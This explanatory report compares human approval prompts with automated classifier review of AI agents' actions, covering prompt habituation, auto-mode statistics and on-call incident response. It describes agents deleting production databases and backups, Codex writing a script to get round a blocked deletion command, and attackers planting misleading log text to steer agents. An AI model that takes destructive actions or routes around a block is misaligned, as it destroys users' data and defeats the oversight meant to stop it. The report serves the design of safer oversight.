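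Blocking actions depends less on the reviewer than referring them does. In the filter example, if the software blocked the 80 harmful actions it recognized, only 20 would go ahead, however careless the engineer was. If it referred them instead, the engineer could still approve all 80. Referral is better when the software wrongly suspects a harmless action, because the engineer can let it through.

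Referral could also produce prompts worth reading. Suppose an agent sends 10,000 harmless actions and 10 harmful ones to a classifier with the error rates above. The classifier would flag about 40 harmless actions and 8 harmful ones, so the engineer would see about 48 prompts and should refuse one in six. With so few prompts, a distinctive design for the most serious ones would also stay unusual.

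### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the two kinds of review in real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts whose owners had agreed to share data. A model graded how much harm the agent had done and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm was defined as harm at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. Among flagged sessions, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those with automated review.

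These are percentages of flagged sessions, and Anthropic did not publish how often it flagged each kind. If its systems flagged 1 percent of manual sessions and 3 percent of automated ones, serious harm would have occurred in 0.063 percent of all manual sessions and 0.072 percent of automated ones, which reverses the ranking. Such a difference in flagging could arise if, for example, a blocked attempt is enough to get a session flagged, because the automated group would then contain many flagged sessions in which nothing bad happened.

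Users also chose their own mode, so the groups may have differed in skill, caution or the kind of work they did. Some of the harm in the manual group may have come from commands that broad permission rules allowed without a prompt, and that harm would be little evidence of how well people review. Automated review lets the agent work longer without stopping, which gives each session more opportunities for harm and could bias the comparison against automated review. The comparison is consistent with automated review being safer, but it cannot show how much safer or rule out that the difference comes from which users chose each mode.

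### Three designs compared over 18 actions

Yan's experiment avoids some of these problems because everyone supervised the same 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. The first group judged every action, and the second judged only those that a model referred to them. The third group first chose "allow," "ask" or "never" for four types of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

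| Design | People | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Total time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 34 | 18 | 60% | 142 |
| Automated review | 44 | 10 | 54% | 120 |
| User-written rules | 35 | 10.9 | 40% | 129 |

The model referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, so the ones that went ahead in the second group were human mistakes. This group spent about 12 seconds on each prompt, compared with 8 in the first, and had more reason to read carefully because 70 percent of its prompts should have been refused, compared with 39 percent. Yet it did not block more of the unrequested actions. People may have taken longer only because the model had removed the easiest decisions. The gap between 60 and 54 percent could easily be due to chance.

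The group that wrote rules did worst, mostly because 114 of their 140 rules were set to "ask". Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 at a prompt, and only 15 ran under an "allow" rule. When a prompt for an unrequested action appeared, this group approved it 67 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent in the first group and 46 percent in the second. Writing rules may have made participants feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment cannot establish this because their own rules determined which prompts they saw.

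Firmer rules would have helped in one category, reading private information. Every such attempt went beyond the request, so a "never" rule would have blocked them all without blocking anything the task required, but only 10 of the 35 people chose it. In other categories, "never" rules blocked 11 actions that the task required.

Compared with approving every action, the rules saved an estimated 13 seconds, with a margin of error ranging from 46 seconds saved to 21 seconds lost. Over weeks of use, the time spent writing rules would matter less. Yan also recruited some people for the rules group after random assignment had ended, but the results were similar when they were excluded.

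### Missed actions and loss of control

Automated review misses some harmful actions, and the user may not find out until the damage is done. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed code change does not authorize overwriting the project's history. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* argues that better models will not fully solve this, because the conversation may not show what the user wants, and an attacker who can mislead the agent may also be able to mislead the model that checks it. It concludes that people should still make the final decision.

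Users can also lose control over which actions need their approval. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tested five commercial agents. They found that the commercial agents often made users choose between frequent prompts and automated review that they could neither inspect nor adjust much. In the Claude chatbot, a tool set to "needs approval" still created an email draft without asking, and the only way to prevent this was to cut off access to the tool. Codex let users turn automated review on or off, but not for individual tools. Only six of the 21 proposed systems clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

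Manual approval, however, gives people less control than it appears to. Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6 percent of dangerous commands. Yan's participants reported feeling equally in control under all three designs, even though one design blocked much less than the others. Automated review should be compared with how people actually review, which varies. Anthropic says automated review is arguably a step backward for someone who checks every action carefully.

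A company can also correct a classifier's mistakes for all its users at once. After the safety firm Apollo Research tested auto mode with artificial attacks, Anthropic gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, and its miss rate on those attacks and a new set fell from 12 to 7 percent. However, an undiscovered flaw also affects every user. Willison thinks automated review is better than constant prompts, but he would still prefer to run agents where they cannot reach anything they could harm.

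Users' loss of control is easier to remedy than the filter's failure to catch some harmful actions. A tool can let users require a prompt for particular actions, and it can list everything it approved without asking. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 58 percent of respondents wanted a lasting record of what the agent had done. A company could have someone check a random sample of the automatic approvals in such a record to estimate how many harmful actions its filter lets through.

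## Engineers confirming an agent's actions during an incident

A sandbox can't contain an agent whose job is to repair live servers, so many companies have a person approve its changes. Nobody appears to have published a study of how on-call engineers' approvals change as an agent makes repeated proposals. We can only estimate the effect from experiments in other settings, which only partly resemble an outage.

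### Research and outage reports

Research on AI operations agents is mostly about whether they find faults correctly. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) reviews work published up to August 2026. It finds fairly strong evidence about agents that read data and diagnose faults, but much less about agents that change systems. It also lists 14 measures of an agent's performance, such as how often the agent attempts a forbidden action, but none of them covers how often the person approving the agent's actions catches a bad one.

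*Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (2026) studies an agent that helps engineers use runbooks, which are written instructions for handling known faults. Its two research questions are whether the agent shortens incidents and whether the runbooks become more specific.

Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, in *AI in SRE*, describe Google's AI Operator, an agent that has worked on thousands of real incidents. An engineer must approve its repairs for critical operations, but in minor incidents it makes repairs without approval. *AI in SRE* does not report how often engineers refuse a repair, or whether refusals become rarer as an incident goes on.

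Public accounts of outages caused by AI agents rarely describe an engineer approving the agent's action after careful thought. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes an agent that acted on its own and caused a 30-hour outage at a company that makes rental software. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, cites a Financial Times report that an Amazon Web Services outage happened after engineers let the company's Kiro agent make changes. Amazon blames user error, and Nolan does not say whether the engineers approved each change.

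Alexey Grigorev, who runs online courses in data engineering, recounts the closest case in Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*. He was using Claude Code to set up a second website with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources. Terraform keeps a state file listing the resources it manages. Grigorev had left his on an old computer, so Terraform started creating duplicates of everything. During the cleanup, he brought over an archive containing the real state file, and Claude unpacked it into the working folder. Claude then suggested deleting everything with one command, "terraform destroy", and he agreed. The state file now listed his live site, so the command deleted that site, including the database and its backups. Amazon recovered a hidden copy about a day later.

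Grigorev approved a harmful action, but habituation probably doesn't explain why. He had switched off permission prompts and agreed to the agent's suggestion in conversation, believing that the state file still listed only the duplicates. The command doesn't name what it deletes, so reading it more carefully would not have helped, though a list of the affected resources might have. He was also setting up a website at the time, not responding to an outage.

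No public account appears to describe an engineer approving a harmful action during an outage after approving a series of harmless ones. This is only weak evidence that such mistakes are rare, because companies keep many incident reports private.

### From the alert to the database change

*How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso and Medrano Llamas, 2026) describes a simulated outage. An alert reaches the on-call engineer, who typically has five minutes to acknowledge it and is then under extreme pressure to limit the harm. The agent fetches the alert's details, searches the logs for anomalies and compares monitoring charts. It recommends a restart, and the engineer reviews the plan and approves it.

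The restart fails. The agent notices that other jobs running in the same place are healthy, which suggests that the problem is in this service's code or settings. The engineer points the agent to the source code, and in under two minutes it finds an error in a recent configuration change. It then drafts a fix for the engineer to review.

The engineer in this example makes only a few decisions, because the agent reads data without asking. A tool that asks about every command would produce far more prompts. In the online shop's outage, such a tool might ask to read 44 logs and charts, restart six web servers and add capacity in four places. The 55th prompt would then be for a change to the database that holds the orders, where a mistake could do the most lasting damage.

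### How an incident compares with the experiments

Some features of an incident probably change how much care an engineer takes with the first prompt without changing how quickly that care declines over later prompts.

| Condition | In the experiments | During an incident | Expected decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number and spacing | From about five a day to dozens in a few minutes | Anything from a few to dozens in an hour, then a gap | More within an incident, less between incidents |
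| Wording | Often identical, sometimes with varied details | One template with varied commands | More |
| Time pressure | Varied, seldom tested separately | Often severe | Unclear, with less care from the start |
| Expertise | Mostly students, online workers and paid testers | Engineers who know the system | Little change, with more care from the start |
| Stakes | Small payments or course credit | Lost sales or data | Little change, with more care from the start |
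| Feedback | Usually none | Often visible within minutes | Less, if harm shows quickly |
| Main task | Often the dialogs themselves | Approval is one job among several | Probably more |

Prompts that arrive close together should cause deeper habituation. Spreading them out allows some recovery but doesn't prevent habituation. Students in the phone experiment became less careful at about five warnings a day.

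Major outages are rare, but engineers may have shorter breaks from confirmation prompts than that suggests. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an Amazon team whose agent carries out about 250 investigations a month. Most alarms are not major outages. Engineers also take turns on call, so each deals with only some of the investigations. But an engineer who also uses the agent for everyday work will keep seeing similar prompts between incidents, which leaves less time for habituation to wear off.

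Google's agent chooses from a fixed set of actions, such as restarts, instead of writing its own commands. This makes it safer, but probably also makes its requests look more alike. The risk of the same request can change with conditions. Papapanagiotou and colleagues give the example of moving traffic away from a group of servers, which may be low-risk normally but high-risk when demand in the region peaks. An engineer who recognizes the request at a glance may not consider what has changed, so the prompt should include that information.

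**Time pressure.** People read less when they are in a hurry, even if they have seen few prompts. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees said, "When I am rushing, I am more mindless." Another said that the lapse might go unnoticed when they were very busy. Time pressure should therefore lower the catch rate from the first prompt. It may also make the catch rate fall faster as prompts repeat, but the dialog experiments can't show this because all their participants were under time pressure.

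Engineers who know the system can recognize bad commands that a student or an online worker would not understand, so they should catch more of them at first. But expertise gives little protection against habituation, which can happen even to someone who understands the command. Clinicians override many of their alerts despite their training, though often for good reasons.

Experts take shortcuts too. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Grigorev, who teaches Terraform, says his remaining problem is overconfidence in his own skill with it.

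In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 70 percent of respondents said they oversee an agent more closely when the work is important or risky, and 31 percent said they check permission requests more carefully at work than on personal projects. In Busse and colleagues' study, bonuses also made people more careful, but by about the same amount after 1 dialog as after 20. High stakes should therefore make engineers more careful throughout an incident, but their care should still decline as the prompts repeat.

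In most of the experiments, nothing visible happened after a careless click. An engineer in an outage is watching to see whether the service recovers, so they soon learn from a failed restart that the agent was wrong. Failures like this made some of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees careful again. If Hall and Rodríguez are right that people respond less to a repeated stimulus because nothing follows it, engineers should also habituate more slowly to prompts with visible results.

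Success is feedback too, though, and six restarts that work give the engineer a reason to approve the next proposal quickly. Feedback can also arrive too late, as when PocketOS's agent deleted the database and its backups in nine seconds.

In the swipe and retyping experiments, participants only had to dismiss dialogs. An on-call engineer may also be talking to colleagues, updating customers and testing other explanations for the fault. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey for the claim that people become more complacent about automation when they are doing several tasks at once. The paper's main claim, that measurements of a person's surroundings can predict when their reviewing will get worse, is still untested.

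However, approving a repair is closer to the engineer's goal than a browser warning is to the goal of someone trying to read a web page. The engineer wants to know whether restarting a server is a good idea, so they should read the requests for the restarts and the database change more carefully. But they probably won't keep reading carefully through 44 requests to look at logs.

### Whether the decline carries over

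There is the strongest reason to expect engineers' attention to prompts to decline within a single long incident, when the prompts look alike, arrive close together and are nearly all harmless. The study of coding agents found a decline under much the same conditions. Hurry and competing tasks would leave engineers with even less attention for each prompt.

The main argument against habituation during incidents is that after a quiet week, an engineer should have recovered much of the attention lost in the last outage. The alarm and the thought of angry customers may sharpen that attention further through sensitization, as the dual-process theory would predict. An engineer who then has to approve only two or three repairs may never become habituated to the prompts during that incident.

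These advantages probably fade over 55 prompts, since sensitization also weakens with repetition and the benefit of a break may not last. A decline therefore seems likely during long incidents, with at least a partial reset between them. It could be much larger or smaller than the decline in the coding study, because the engineers would start with more knowledge and have more to lose.

Bilal and colleagues recommend testing agents with incident replays, in which the agent works with real data from a past outage but software only simulates its repairs. A company could also use these replays to train and test the engineers who approve the agent's actions, safely placing one harmful proposal at a random point in each. Engineers who knew it was an exercise might feel less pressure than in a real outage.

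### An illustration with 55 prompts

In the coding study, testers caught about 17 percent of harmful proposals early in a session and 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. At those rates, an engineer would miss a harmful proposal about 83 percent of the time if it came fifth and 95 percent of the time if it came 55th. Engineers' actual rates may differ, because the testers were not repairing systems they were responsible for.

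If the agent could read logs and charts without asking, only the six restarts and four capacity changes would need approval before the database change, making it the 11th prompt. If the early catch rate still applied at that point, a harmful change would get through 83 percent of the time instead of 95 percent. Removing the reads therefore helps, but even the early catch rate is only 17 percent.

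The database change could also have its own form, with a layout no other action uses. The form could name the database, describe what the change would do and explain how it follows from the agent's earlier steps. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, a full explanation of this kind lowered the odds of approving an unsafe action by a factor of about 3.9 compared with a short description. The same reduction in odds would lower the 83 percent to 56 percent.

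| Arrangement | Prompts before the database change | Harmful changes that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Approval for everything | 54 | 95% |
| No approval for reads | 10 | 83% |
| No approval for reads, and a separate form for the database | 10 | 56% |

The last figure depends on the untested assumption that a better explanation helps a hurried engineer as much as it helped volunteers judging 12 actions. The percentages apply only when the agent proposes a harmful change. If that happened in 1 incident in 100, the first arrangement would let a harmful change through in about 1 incident in 105, and the last in about 1 in 179.

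At 30 seconds per prompt, removing the prompts for reads also saves 22 minutes, and the engineer could use several of those minutes to check the database change.

Reads may make up an even larger share of a real agent's tool calls than of this one's. In Somarouthu's team, 96.9 percent of the agent's calls are reads, so a run of 55 calls would include only one or two that aren't. That agent mainly investigates faults, and an agent that also repairs them would make more changes.

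Reads also carry some risk. Logs can contain private information, and a heavy query can slow down a database that is already overloaded. Bilal and colleagues also warn that an attacker can put misleading text in a log to influence the agent's later actions. Asking the engineer to approve each read does little about this, because the engineer can't tell from the request what the log contains. Restricting which data the agent can reach would protect against more of these problems.

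The separate form works only if every database change must go through it. Grigorev repeats a story about a user who blocked Codex from running a deletion command, and Codex then wrote a Python script that did the same thing. The agent's credentials should therefore not allow it to change the database in any other way. Google requires tools built for its agents to support a dry run, which predicts the effects of an action before anything changes. A form that displayed the result of a dry run would have been useful to Grigorev, whose command did not show what it would delete.

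### Advice on production changes

Anthropic ends its report of the coding study by recommending that people review Claude's actions themselves when the agent makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. This advice seems to conflict with the study's results, since the automated classifier caught far more of the dangerous commands than the testers did, but Anthropic says the classifier does not eliminate risk.

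Replacing the classifier with a reviewer like the average tester would let about 86 of every 100 dangerous changes go ahead, instead of 11. Adding such a reviewer to the classifier would improve safety only slightly. Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 89.6 percent of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0 percent for the classifier alone.

The advice makes more sense if the engineer is a much better reviewer than the testers were. In Yan's experiment, people who judged every action blocked 60 percent of the unrequested ones. If an engineer caught the same share of the classifier's misses, the number of dangerous changes that go ahead would fall from 11 in 100 to between four and five. An engineer who knows the system and sees only a few prompts might manage this, but the classifier's misses are probably harder to spot than most harmful actions.

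Engineers may also have information that the agent lacks, such as that a colleague is halfway through moving the database. Many developers want a person to decide for that reason. In the survey in *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026), respondents wanted AI to take over tedious operations work but insisted on human approval for changes to production. One respondent did not expect an agent to have enough background to make the right decision during an incident. These preferences don't show how well engineers use that control.

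Automated review can catch mistakes at production scale too. Anthropic describes an internal case where Claude tried to stop processes across roughly two thousand pods (small groups of running programs) and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran. The advice is therefore best read as keeping the classifier on and having a person also review the few changes that could do lasting damage.

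Following the advice takes some preparation, because Claude Code's auto mode normally runs a change without a prompt if the classifier allows it. Users' own permission rules still apply in auto mode, except for very broad ones that allow almost anything. A team can therefore write a rule that requires approval for commands that change production. Google's system can also require two people to approve some actions. A second engineer who had not seen the previous 54 prompts would review the database change with fresher attention, although each engineer might rely on the other to check it.
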